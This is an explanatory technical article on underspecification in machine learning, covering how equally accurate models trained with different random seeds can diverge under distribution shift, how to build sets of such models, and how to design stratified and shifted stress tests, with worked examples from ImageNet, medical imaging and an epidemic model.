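# Stress Tests for Trained Models That Are Equally Accurate but Behave Differently

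## Why models with the same test accuracy can behave differently

A training pipeline is underspecified when it can produce many models that are equally accurate on ordinary test data but behave differently on other data. For example, an eye clinic might train an image classifier twice on the same photographs, get the same test score both times, and later find that one of the models does badly on pictures from a new camera. The test score didn't reveal this difference because all the test pictures came from the old camera. Engineers look for such differences with stress tests, which check required behaviour that the ordinary score doesn't measure. These tests may score subgroups separately, change the data in a specific way, or compare a model's outputs on matched versions of one input.

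### Training runs, test sets and random seeds

A training pipeline is the procedure that turns training data into a trained model. It includes the data, the type of model, the settings, and the checks engineers make before accepting the result. Each training run executes the pipeline once and produces one trained model. A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights, often millions of them. To train one, the run starts with random weights, passes the training examples through the network in small batches, and after each batch moves the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error.

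Before training starts, engineers randomly set aside part of the data as a held-out test set. The finished model's accuracy on this set is called in-distribution accuracy because the test examples come from the same source as the training examples. It is a good estimate of how the model will do on more data of the same kind, but it guarantees nothing about other kinds of data. Distribution shift occurs when the patients, cameras or sentences a model encounters in use differ statistically from those in the training data. Engineers have to measure accuracy under shift separately.

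Each training run starts with a random seed, a number from which the computer generates a sequence of "random" numbers. The same seed always gives the same sequence. The seed usually fixes the starting weights and the order of the training examples. It also governs dropout, which switches off a random share of the network's units at each step so that the output does not depend too heavily on a few of them. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) also lists hardware among the arbitrary choices that can shape a trained model. None of these choices carries information about the task, so an engineer has no reason to prefer seed 12 to seed 13.

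Starting weights, data order and dropout each have measurable effects, which differ in size. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained 100 copies of a small network for each source of randomness while holding the other two fixed. On a dataset of spoken letter names, with batches of 32 examples, accuracy averaged between 86.2% and 86.4% whichever source they varied. The standard deviation across the 100 copies was 1.6 percentage points for starting weights, 1.2 for data order and 0.9 for dropout. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, it was 0.3 points for all three. Changing the starting weights also often produced the most disagreement about individual test examples. The experiment used small networks and no shifted data, so it only shows how much runs differ on inputs similar to the training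 data.

### Defining the set of equally accurate models

A compact notation comes from D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the function class, that is, all the functions that a given type of model can express. Let $P$ be the distribution of inputs $X$ and correct answers $Y$ from which the training data come. A loss $\ell$ puts a number on each mistake. The predictive risk of a model $f$ is its average loss on that distribution:

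$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(X), Y)]$$

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, predictive risk is the error rate, and in-distribution accuracy is an estimate of one minus that rate. Within $\mathcal{F}$ there is a near-optimal subset $\mathcal{F}^*$, which contains every function whose predictive risk is about as low as the best. With an explicit tolerance $\varepsilon$, the condition for membership is

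$$R_P(f) \le \min_{f' \in \mathcal{F}} R_P(f') + \varepsilon$$

If all goes well, a training run returns some member of $\mathcal{F}^*$, and the seed helps to determine which one. Suppose the clinic also needs the model to work on a second distribution $Q$, the pictures from the new camera. Neither the training nor the test uses any information about $Q$. If $R_Q(f)$ is nearly the same for every member of $\mathcal{F}^*$ that the pipeline can return, it matters little which one the clinic gets. If $R_Q(f)$ varies a lot, the pipeline is underspecified with respect to the new camera, and the clinic's result there depends on an arbitrarily chosen seed. The same pipeline may be well specified for some other requirement.

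Nobody can list all of $\mathcal{F}^*$ for a neural network. In practice, researchers train a few dozen copies and keep those whose accuracy falls within a stated tolerance. Many papers call this set of equally accurate models a Rashomon set. Apicella and colleagues tried tolerances from 0.1 to 3 percentage points. The accuracies in such a set can be very close. In their seed-only experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image network, on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, and accuracy was 75.9%, give or take 0.11 points. If models in the set disagree, the pipeline does not fully determine how a model behaves. But the set is only a sample of what the pipeline can produce, so even if all 50 copies agree, another could behave differently.

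Models with the same accuracy can make different mistakes. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) gives a small example with 100 points in four groups of 25, one at each corner of a square. Two opposite corners are positive and the other two are negative, so no straight line separates the classes, and a linear classifier can get at most three corners right. Four classifiers do this, each getting a different corner wrong, so all four score 75%. Any two of them disagree on 50 of the 100 points, those in the two corners that one or the other gets wrong.

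When a question has two possible answers, two models disagree on a case only if exactly one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement can't exceed the sum of their error rates. Two models with 5% error each can disagree on at most 10% of cases from the training distribution. This limit doesn't hold when the distribution shifts. Held-out accuracy doesn't limit the errors either model makes on pictures from the new camera, so the test scores don't rule out the models disagreeing about every picture. A difference that is barely visible on the ordinary test set can therefore become large elsewhere.

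*Revisiting Rashomon* (D'Amour, 2021) reports that greater accuracy in the preceding decade did not lead models to imitate nature's inner workings more closely. The gains in image recognition and language processing came from ever larger function classes, whose members often predict well by using cues that people ignore or cannot see. Enlarging the function class $\mathcal{F}$ can lower the best achievable risk and multiply the ways of reaching it.

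### An epidemic with three futures

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate the idea with a two-parameter model of an epidemic, which is simple enough to work through by hand.

Divide a population into susceptible, infectious and recovered people, and write $S$ and $I$ for the shares that are susceptible and infectious. Each infectious person passes the disease to $\beta$ people a day while everyone around is susceptible, and stays infectious for $D$ days on average. The shares then change as follows:

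$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\beta S I, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \beta S I - \frac{I}{D}$$

In the first weeks almost everybody is susceptible, so $S$ is close to 1 and the second equation reduces to $dI/dt \approx (\beta - 1/D)\,I$. Infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, so the early case counts determine this difference but give almost no information about $\beta$ or $D$ separately. If the observed rate is 0.2 a day, so infections double about every three and a half days, then every pair with $\beta - 1/D = 0.2$ fits the counts equally well. More counts from the same weeks make the estimate of the rate more precise but do not help distinguish the pairs. Holding back some of the early days as a test set does not help either, because all the pairs predict those days correctly.

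The later course of the epidemic depends on the reproduction number $R_0 = \beta D$, the number of people whom one infectious person infects in a fully susceptible population. To find the peak, divide the second equation by the first, which gives $dI/dS = -1 + 1/(R_0 S)$. Integrating from the start of the outbreak, where $S \approx 1$ and $I \approx 0$, yields $I = 1 - S + (\ln S)/R_0$. Infections stop rising when $S$ has fallen to $1/R_0$, and at that moment

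$$I_{\text{peak}} = 1 - \frac{1 + \ln R_0}{R_0}$$

Three pairs with the same early growth then lead to very different outcomes. The last column gives the share of the population that must be immune to stop an outbreak from taking off, $1 - 1/R_0$.

| $\beta$ (per day) | $D$ (days) | Early growth (per day) | $R_0$ | Share infectious at the peak | Share immune to prevent spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
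| 0.7 | 2 | 0.2 | 1.4 | about 5% | 29% |
| 0.3 | 10 | 0.2 | 3 | about 30% | 67% |
| 0.25 | 20 | 0.2 | 5 | about 48% | 80% |

In a city of one million, a planner who trusts the first pair would prepare for about 45,000 people to be infectious at once, while one who trusts the third pair would prepare for about 480,000, even though both models fit all the available data.

The initial guess plays the same role here as the seed does in a neural network. A fitting program that adjusts $\beta$ and $D$ step by step until the fit stops improving will end somewhere on the curve $\beta - 1/D = 0.2$, at a point that depends on the initial guess. The program reports one pair of values, with no sign that a different guess would have produced another. Choosing between the pairs requires information beyond the case counts. If doctors follow a few dozen patients and learn that people stay infectious for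 ten days, then $D = 10$ and $\beta$ must be 0.3, which leaves only one row of the table. With an image classifier, the missing information is harder to state because no single parameter stands for "works on the new camera", but it also has to come from somewhere other than the ordinary test score.

### Overfitting, structural failure and underspecification

A model that disappoints in use may do so for several reasons, and the remedy depends on which it is.

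Overfitting is the most familiar kind of failure. An overfitted model matches accidental features of its training examples, as a very wiggly curve might pass through every daily case count, including those from days when a laboratory reported late. It scores well on the training data but poorly on held-out data, so an ordinary test set exposes the problem, as it is designed to.

Structural failure, by contrast, occurs when the training distribution itself favours the wrong answer, so the ordinary test doesn't detect it. In the epidemic example, if health authorities had expanded testing by 5% a day during those first weeks, reported cases would have grown at about 0.25 a day while infections grew at 0.2. Every fit to the reported cases would then have overstated the growth in infections, whatever the seed or initial guess.

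A real skin cancer classifier may have learned to treat surgical ink as a sign of cancer. Doctors often mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before they cut it out. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested a neural network that was on the European market as a medical device and had been trained on more than 120,000 images. The researchers photographed 130 moles and melanomas with and without ink. Without ink, the network correctly cleared 84.1% of the 107 benign moles. With ink on the same moles, it cleared 45.8%, and false alarms rose from 17 to 58. When the researchers cropped the marks out of the pictures, it cleared 97.2%. They suggest this may have happened because marks were especially common on the melanomas in the training images.

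D'Amour and colleagues argue that if that is right, the failure is structural. When the test images come from the same archive, a model that uses the ink has lower predictive risk than one that ignores it, so every accurate run should learn to use it. The skin study examined only one network, so it could not check whether every accurate run does. The remedy for a structural failure is to change what training favours, for example by removing the marked images or adding marked benign moles, since retraining with another seed would not help.

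A training pipeline is underspecified when its training distribution permits both good and bad models, and the pipeline may return either. Its runs perform similarly on held-out data but fail in different ways elsewhere. D'Amour and Heller point out that a pipeline with no explicit defect can still return models that behave unexpectedly. Training an underspecified pipeline with a different random seed may well give a better model, but this can't be known without testing the behaviour in question.

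In practice, structural failure can be distinguished from underspecification by training several copies of a model and testing them all on the shifted data. If each loses about fifteen points of accuracy, the cause is probably structural. If some lose two and others thirty, the pipeline is underspecified. In principle, the two causes may often occur together. For example, if a cue like ink helped only a little on the training distribution, some runs would rely on it heavily and others hardly at all. The average drop in accuracy across runs would then reflect the structural part, and the spread would reflect the underspecified part.

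### Where the idea came from

Breiman (2001) used the name "Rashomon effect" for the existence of many different models with about the same error. The name comes from a Japanese film in which four people report the same facts of a crime but tell very different stories about it. In one example, a linear regression uses the best five of thirty predictors. There are about 140,000 possible choices, and usually many of the resulting equations fit within 1% of the best but differ in which variables are important. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, with new random starting weights each time, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

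Breiman was concerned with explanation, and with which of the many equations a scientist should believe. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, summarizes his inference that the existence of many equally good models prevents a modeller from determining which one generated the data. Marx and colleagues studied what this means for decisions about individuals. Two models can use different variables and still make the same predictions, so the Rashomon effect can be present without changing anyone's outcome. They used the term predictive multiplicity only for cases where the predictions conflict. In data on US criminal defendants, a model only 1% less accurate than the best one gave conflicting predictions of reoffending for over 17% of the people.

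The 2020 preprint on underspecification added stress tests and scale. Its forty authors tested models in image classification, medical imaging, language processing, health records and genomics for behaviour that ordinary accuracy does not measure. D'Amour recalls that models with nearly identical test-set results varied much more on the stress tests, sometimes by an order of magnitude. He noticed only after the project was over that Breiman's essay had included a small version of the experiment. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) published the final version under the same title in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. It defines a pipeline as the full procedure for training and validating a model. Because the definition includes validation, an engineer who adds a stress test to the checks changes the pipeline, even if the data and the network stay the same, and may make it less underspecified.

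The problem remains open, and it affects research claims as well as products. By an earlier estimate, 86% of medical-imaging papers on classification have more than a 5% chance of falsely claiming that their model beats another. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds the variation between random seeds, which that estimate left out, and finds that papers need more evidence to claim that their model is better.

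## Training the set of models to compare

One trained model can't show whether its pipeline is underspecified, because there is nothing to compare it with. The procedure in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* therefore uses several, and has five steps:

1. Fix the training data, the held-out test set and the settings of the pipeline.
2. Choose an arbitrary detail to vary, such as the random seed.
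3. Retrain the model several times, changing only that detail.
4. Measure the in-distribution accuracy of every run, and confirm that the runs are near enough to equal.
5. Apply the stress tests to every model in the set and compare the results.

Engineers usually replace runs that fail at the fourth step. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (Heilmann, Corbucci and Cerrato, 2026) describes the common practice of training models from new random starting weights, rejecting any that miss the performance limits, and repeating until the set has the planned number. The paper's definition of the set allows several performance measures, each with its own threshold, so an eye clinic could require models to be equally accurate and to miss disease at the same rate.

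The rejection rule should use only in-distribution results, because dropping runs that do badly on the stress test removes the divergence the test is meant to find. Recording how many runs failed also helps, since the failure rate varies by task. Coakley and Gundersen (2026), in *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, trained 100 copies of a model in each of 186 experiments and found nearly three times as many unusually bad runs in time series forecasting as in image classification.

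### Choosing what to vary

Changing only the seed of the last training stage produces a set of models with the least compute. Many models are pretrained on a large general dataset and then fine-tuned on the task of interest, and repeating only the fine-tuning takes a small fraction of the total compute. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, fine-tuned 50 copies of each of four image networks on each of five medical datasets. The copies differed only in the random starting weights of the final layer. Even so, the copies of one network disagreed on 1.2% of the blood cell images, and those of another disagreed on half of the breast ultrasound images.

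Fine-tuned copies of a network share everything it learned in pretraining. To see how much a model's behavior depends on the pretraining seed, an engineer has to repeat pretraining, the most compute-intensive part of the work, with different seeds. D'Amour and colleagues did this with five seeds for the language model BERT. Varying the initialization scheme, the rule for setting the starting weights, takes less compute. When D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned an image network called BiT (Big Transfer), they started the new weights at zero in ten runs, drew them from a uniform distribution in ten others, and drew them from a bell curve in the remaining ten.

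Hyperparameters are settings that the engineer chooses before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step. It makes sense to vary them if the engineer picked them for convenience and has no reason to prefer one value to a neighbouring one. But changing them is more likely to alter accuracy, and each run whose accuracy falls outside the tolerance wastes computing time.

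Varying the architecture, the layout of the network, makes the same problem worse. *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?* (2021) trained 500 architectures once each on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and trained two of them 250 times each. Error rates for the middle half of the architectures ran from 11.5% to 15.5%, a much wider range than retraining a single architecture produced. Most pairs of architectures would therefore fail a tolerance of half a point. Architectures also belong to different pipelines, so a difference between two of them reflects the engineer's choice of model, whereas a difference between seeds reflects chance within one pipeline.

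Changing only the random seed produces just part of the set of equally accurate models, so it tends to understate how much they can differ. In *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021), the share of test examples that exactly one of two models got right grew as their training methods became more different, from a new initialization at one end to a different training dataset at the other. *Trivial or impossible* (2021) reports a contrary result on ImageNet. Networks agreed about which images were hard to nearly the same degree whether they differed in architecture, in optimizer (the rule for updating the weights), or only in the randomness of the graphics processor. All of these comparisons scored about 0.7 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected from independent models. The paper attributes this to the test images, most of which are either easy for every model or too hard for all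 of them.

Both experiments used ordinary test images, so the agreement on ImageNet may not carry over to shifted data. Agreement between seeds therefore doesn't show that a pipeline's models will behave alike under shift, so D'Amour and colleagues treat their own retraining as a conservative probe.

### Which sources of randomness matter most

A seed controls several random choices at once, and recent experiments have tried to separate them. Two of these experiments report the spread for each source of randomness, which the table gives as the standard deviation between runs. *The FID Lottery* (2026) covers image generators, scored by FID, which measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones. Training these models uses random noise at every step, in addition to random starting weights and data order. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) covers a language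 model with 300 million parameters, with five runs for each condition.

| What varied between runs | Image generator (FID) | Language model (loss) |
|---|---|---|
| All sources | 0.438 | 0.0082 |
| Starting weights only | 0.294 | 0.0076 |
| Data order only | 0.221 | 0.0072 |
| Training noise only | 0.336 | not applicable |

The effects of the sources overlap, since their variances add up to more than the measured total. For the image generator, independent sources would give a spread of $\sqrt{0.294^2 + 0.221^2 + 0.336^2} \approx 0.50$, but the measured spread is 0.44. For the language model, they would give 0.0105, but the measured spread is 0.0082. Varying a single source produces between half and nine tenths of the full spread. The differences between the sources are small for the language model, and with five runs per condition they could easily be chance.

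Which source of randomness matters most depends on the setting. In experiments by Apicella and colleagues on tabular data, varying only the starting weights gave nearly the same spread and disagreement as varying everything, but on images no source clearly stood out. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) suggests that data order has slightly more influence than starting weights on which kinds of text contribute most to a language model's training, although this is not a measure of accuracy. In the image generators, data order mostly had no effect on FID, but a few runs came out much worse than the rest.

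*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) provides the most direct evidence for stress tests. It combined three data orders with five sets of starting weights. Data order and starting weights changed accuracy on data unlike the training data by about the same amount, but neither changed in-distribution accuracy. An engineer with no evidence about a particular pipeline should therefore vary everything the seed controls.

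A seed may not control every random part of training, so it helps to check which parts it does control. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), which describes a model for images and text, reports that the seed set the starting weights and dropout but never reached the code that shuffled the data. All three runs in each group saw the examples in the same order, so the reported spread is probably too small.

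Hardware and software also add randomness, for example through rounding errors that depend on the order in which a graphics processor adds numbers. Coakley and Gundersen cite an earlier experiment in which this randomness alone changed overall accuracy by up to 2.9% and accuracy on a single class by up to 52.4%. A stratified test could detect the change within a class even when overall accuracy looks stable.

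The choice of training examples may matter more than any of this. For the medical network in *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026), the score had a standard deviation of 0.005 when only the batch order changed and 0.012 when the division of the data changed, though the second figure comes from only three divisions. The retraining procedure holds the data fixed, so it doesn't measure what would happen if the clinic had collected a different sample of patients.

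### Setting the tolerance

The tolerance for "equally accurate" should depend on how precisely the test set can measure accuracy. Take two models that classify the same $n$ test images, and let $d$ be the share of images that exactly one of them gets right. If the models are equally good, each image adds $+1$ to the difference in their scores with probability $d/2$, subtracts 1 with probability $d/2$, and otherwise adds nothing. The difference in accuracy then has a standard error of

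$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

If $d$ is 10%, the standard error is 1 percentage point with 1,000 test images and 0.14 points with 50,000. With a tolerance of about two standard errors, models would count as equally accurate when the measured difference between them could be sampling noise. This agrees with *Rashomon Capacity* (2022), which puts the usual tolerance on the order of $1/\sqrt{n}$.

Lockfisch and colleagues criticize fixed limits, such as 1% of loss, as ad hoc and calculate one for each dataset instead. They put a 95% confidence interval around the error rate of the best of their 50 copies, using the Clopper-Pearson method, which is exact for counts of right and wrong answers. The limit is the smallest higher error rate whose interval does not overlap the first. On retinal scans, the best ResNet-50 had an error rate of 9.1% on 1,000 test images, so any copy with an error rate below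 13.1% counted as equal. On the validation set of 10,832 images, the margin was 0.6 points, from 2.0% to 2.6%. With 156 breast ultrasound images, it was 12.2 points. By this standard, only two of the 1,000 models in the main experiment were worse than the best.

That standard is lenient, as the researchers acknowledge, because it ignores that all the models are tested on the same images. McNemar's test, which uses only the images that exactly one of two models gets right, is stricter. By that test, only 6 of the other 49 copies of a network called ConvNeXt, trained on abdominal scans, were indistinguishable from the best one on the test set. But the best copy's score is partly due to luck, and 33 of the other 49 were indistinguishable from the copy trained first. It is therefore better to choose the reference model before looking at the test scores.

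A tolerance that is too loose lets in weaker models. Differences on the stress test may then show only that some runs trained badly, which an ordinary test would have revealed. The set also grows very fast as the tolerance loosens. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) gives a formula for yes-or-no decisions about $N$ people. For large $N$, the number of different sets of predictions within the tolerance $\varepsilon$ grows roughly as $B(\varepsilon)^N$, where $B$ rises from 1 to 2 as $\varepsilon$ increases. With 1,000 people, raising $B$ from 1.01 to 1.02 increases the number of sets from about 21,000 to about 400 million.

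If the tolerance is too tight, it selects runs by chance. For example, if fifty equally good runs are scored on 1,000 test images and $d$ is 10%, chance alone gives their scores a standard deviation of $\sqrt{d/2n}$, or 0.7 points, and the best score will be about 1.6 points above the average. A tolerance of 0.5 points below the best would keep about three runs, which would be no better than the others on new data. The engineer would discard most of the evidence about how much the runs differ.

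*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) contains a formula that guards against this. To keep the probability of wrongly excluding a given qualified model below $\delta$, widen the tolerance by

$$2B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

$B$ is the largest possible difference in loss between a model and the reference on one example, which is 1 for right-or-wrong scoring. With 10,000 test examples and $\delta = 5\%$, the extra margin is 2.4 points. This is much wider than two standard errors because the guarantee covers the worst case.

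No single tolerance is right, so it is sensible to repeat the analysis with several. Apicella and colleagues used ten, and on CIFAR-10 disagreement stopped growing at moderate tolerances. They also found that the number of models in the set does not reliably indicate how much they differ. On the tabular data, changing the data order gave larger sets than changing the starting weights, but the models in them disagreed less.

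### Three checks for underspecification

Once the set is ready, D'Amour and colleagues look at three properties of its stress-test results. The first is the size of the spread, which should be large compared with the spread of in-distribution accuracy or, if the two scores are on different scales, with a familiar difference, such as the gap between two well-known architectures.

The second question is whether in-distribution accuracy predicts the stress-test score. They measure this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two scores put the models in the same order and near 0 if the orders are unrelated. A high correlation suggests that the tolerance is too loose, since the models that did badly under stress tended to be slightly less accurate in distribution.

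The third is whether the models differ systematically. A small stress test gives noisy results, so even equally good models could score very differently. The engineer needs evidence that some models are better at the task, or that they handle the inputs in recognizably different ways.

*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) shows that the first and third checks can give different results. Le and Cao trained ten small networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and stopped training each one when its test accuracy reached 99.4%. For each of 100 test images, they then used a program to try to prove that no change up to a given size in any pixel could alter the network's answer. The standard deviation between networks was 0.057 points for accuracy and as high as 28.9 points for the share of images with a successful proof. Stopping on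 test accuracy makes the networks look more equal than they are, but that alone can't explain a gap this large.

They also split the 100 images into halves and checked whether networks with more proofs on one half also had more on the other. On MNIST the correlation was above 0.96, so the differences between networks were systematic. Another task was to detect frost in photographs of the surface of Mars. The spread there was still large, at up to 11.8 points, but the correlation fell as low as 0.31, so much of the apparent difference between those networks depended on which images were in the test.

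### The ImageNet study

D'Amour and colleagues applied the procedure to two image classifiers. The first was ResNet-50, in the 50 runs already described, which differed only in random seed. The second was BiT, a larger network pretrained on the JFT-300M image collection. They fine-tuned BiT on ImageNet 30 times from the same checkpoint, using the three initialization schemes described above. Its in-distribution accuracy was 86.2% ± 0.09 points, a spread about as small as ResNet-50's 0.11.

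Two ResNet-50 runs gave different predictions on 16% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, so $d$ is at most 16%. At that value, two standard errors of the difference in accuracy are about 0.36 points, more than three times the spread between the runs. Practically all fifty runs are therefore as accurate as a typical run, within this margin.

Both stress tests use shifted data. ImageNet-C consists of the validation images with artificial damage, such as pixelation or simulated snow, and the researchers report results for the most severe level. ObjectNet consists of crowdsourced photographs of objects from 113 ImageNet classes in varied settings and positions. The table gives the average accuracy and, in brackets, the standard deviation between runs in percentage points.

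| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelation | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The spread passes the first check most clearly on pixelated images for ResNet-50 and on altered contrast for BiT, where it is about twenty times the in-distribution spread. Two ResNet-50 runs that tie on ordinary photographs could easily score 17% and 22% on pixelated ones. The spread grows much less when brightness is altered. On ObjectNet, it is about twice the in-distribution spread for ResNet-50 and five times for BiT, which is still only half a percentage point.

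In-distribution accuracy did not predict the ImageNet-C results. Every 95% confidence interval for the correlation included zero. On ObjectNet, the interval included zero for ResNet-50 (rank correlation 0.22, interval −0.06 to 0.47) but not for BiT (0.47, interval 0.13 to 0.71). Some of the BiT runs that did better on ObjectNet were also slightly better on ordinary images, so BiT only partly passes the second check.

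Sampling noise can't account for the large ImageNet-C spreads. With 50,000 images, it could give a score a standard deviation of at most 0.22 points, a tenth of the standard deviation across ResNet-50 runs on pixelated images. For ObjectNet, where the spread is small, the researchers used a permutation test, which estimates how much the scores would vary if the errors fell at random among the models. A spread as large as the observed one would be rare under that assumption ($p$ = 0.002 for ResNet-50 and below 0.001 for BiT). The spread on the ordinary test set would be common ($p$ = 0.203 and 0.474), so there is little evidence that any run was really better than another on ordinary photographs.

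The researchers also counted how often two runs gave different answers to the same image. ResNet-50 runs disagreed on 16% of ImageNet images, 25% of the ImageNet images from classes that also appear in ObjectNet, and 51% of ObjectNet images. For BiT the figures were 6%, 9% and 25%. Models that make more mistakes have more room to disagree, and most of the extra disagreement on ObjectNet goes along with lower accuracy. ResNet-50 was wrong on 24% of ImageNet and 74% of ObjectNet, so its disagreement was about two thirds of its error rate on both. For BiT the ratio of disagreement to error rose only from 0.46 on ImageNet to 0.53 on ObjectNet. The permutation test is therefore better evidence that the seed produced systematically different models.

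## Designing the stress test

D'Amour and colleagues tested ResNet-50 and BiT on image collections that other researchers had built. An engineer with a particular application usually has to build the test, and should start from the behaviour the application requires.

### Stating the requirement

"The model should be robust" is too vague to test, because no result could contradict it. A testable requirement specifies the inputs, the output that matters, and the largest acceptable difference. Suppose the eye clinic's model uses a photograph of the retina to decide whether to refer the patient to a specialist, and the new camera takes darker pictures. The clinic might write: "When a trained grader can read both a normal and a darker photograph of the same eye, the model makes the same decision on both for at least 98% of eyes, and its accuracy on the darker photographs is at most 2 percentage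 points lower." The clinic should set these limits before seeing any results, or it may be tempted to choose limits that its favourite model meets.

Requirements come from people who know the application. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) examines a prostate cancer risk model whose predictions can contradict clinicians' expectations, and how this relates to underspecification. Some requirements are for the output to change rather than stay the same. For example, a doctor might expect predicted risk to rise, other things being equal, with the blood level of PSA, a protein that prostate tumours often raise.

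*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* describes stratified, shifted and contrastive tests. They differ in the data they need and in how they score a model's outputs. The clinic could use any of them to test its requirement about dark photographs.

### Stratified tests

A stratified test splits an existing test set by an attribute and scores each part separately. If $A$ is the attribute and $D'$ the test set, the stratum for the value $a$ is

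$$D'_a = \{(x_i, y_i) \in D' : A_i = a\}$$

The clinic could measure the brightness of its 1,000 test photographs and compare the model's accuracy on the darkest fifth with its accuracy on the rest.

Overall accuracy is the average of the stratum accuracies, weighted by size, so failure on a small stratum barely lowers it. If a stratum holds 5% of the images, two models that differ by 20 points there and are equal elsewhere differ by only 1 point overall. They could easily count as equally accurate even though one is much less accurate for that group of patients.

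The test needs no new images, but it needs the attribute for every example and enough examples in each stratum. In a stratum of 50 photographs with an accuracy of 90%, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1/50}$, or about 4 percentage points. The test also covers only conditions in the test set. If the old camera never took a very dark picture, the clinic has no stratum for very dark pictures.

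Strata can differ in more than the attribute being tested, a problem called confounding. For example, cataracts cloud the lens, which makes retinal photographs darker and harder to read. Suppose the model is right for 92% of eyes without a cataract and 80% of eyes with one, whatever the brightness of the photograph. If 10% of the bright photographs and 60% of the dark ones show eyes with cataracts, accuracy is $0.9 \times 92 + 0.1 \times 80 = 90.8\%$ on the bright ones and $0.4 \times 92 + 0.6 \times 80 = 84.8\%$ on the dark ones. The test shows a gap of 6 points even though brightness has no effect on accuracy. Comparing bright and dark photographs separately for eyes with and without cataracts would remove the gap.

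Labels may also be less reliable in one stratum, for example because graders make more mistakes on dark photographs. Take a yes-or-no question on which a share $e$ of the labels is wrong, independently of the model's mistakes. A model with true accuracy $a$ then appears to have an accuracy of

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

A model with a true accuracy of 95% has a measured accuracy of 93.2% if 2% of the labels are wrong, and 86% if 10% are. Label errors also multiply the measured difference between two models by $1-2e$, where $e$ is the fraction of labels that are wrong, so the models look more alike than they are. The attribute labels can be wrong too, which is a problem with skin tone in dermatology.

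Confounding matters less when the clinic compares several models on the same stratum, because they are all tested on the same patients and labels. A wide spread in their results on the dark photographs would still show that the models differ, although brightness might not be the reason.

### Shifted tests

A shifted test draws its examples from a distribution $P'$ that differs from the training distribution $P$ in a specific way, and gives a score for the whole set. One way to get $P'$ is to apply a transformation $T$ to each input and keep the label, so that $(x, y)$ becomes $(T(x), y)$, as in ImageNet-C. Another way is to collect data differently, as in ObjectNet.

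The clinic could digitally darken all 1,000 test photographs, or it could photograph several hundred new patients with the new camera. Darkening costs almost nothing and changes only brightness. New photographs are the kind the model will be used on, but collecting them takes time and graders. The new camera may also differ in colour and sharpness, so the clinic would not know which difference caused a drop in accuracy.

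A transformation can change the correct answer for an image. Some referrals depend on tiny bleeds in the retina, which darkening may hide. The label would still be "refer", but a grader who saw only the dark copy would not refer the patient, so the test would count a reasonable reading as an error. To check for this, a grader can read a sample of the dark copies without seeing the originals. If the grades change, the transformation is too strong.

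It is generally difficult to choose how strong a transformation should be. Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) note in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* that a weak transformation may barely change the scores, a strong one may produce unrealistic images, and the best strength probably varies with the dataset and the model. They also checked whether results under simple transformations predict results on a real new scanner. Using three architectures with three seeds each, they trained nine classifiers to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from one make of scanner and nine to do so in X-rays from another. They then tested each classifier on images from the other make.

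The real scores fell on one make and rose on the other. Artificially changing brightness, contrast, sharpness and blur produced a smaller fall and did not reproduce the rise. Sharpening came closest, but its effect on the scores had a correlation of only 0.30 with the real change. One likely reason is that engineers already apply similar transformations to the training images, so these tests make a model look more robust than it is.

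Stammel and colleagues then used a generative model to redraw each X-ray as if the other scanner had taken it, while largely preserving the patient's anatomy. Scores on these images had a correlation of 0.93 with the real change. The generated images are therefore much better at predicting whether a new scanner will do harm, but they may not help much in choosing between models. Kendall's $\tau$, the share of classifier pairs that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders, was 0.49. Eighteen classifiers form 153 pairs, so about 75 more pairs agreed than disagreed. The generated images gave the right direction of change for every classifier. If nine classifiers improved and nine got worse, that alone would put 81 pairs in the right order, enough to account for the whole surplus. The ranking among classifiers facing the same change of scanner would then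 have been no better than chance.

The results varied by task. For classifiers trained on patients of one sex and tested on the other, $\tau$ was 0.70. In mammography, the correlation with the real change was 0.69, and tests on the generated images underestimated how much the scores fell. Training the generative model also requires X-rays from the target scanner, though they don't need to be labeled with diagnoses.

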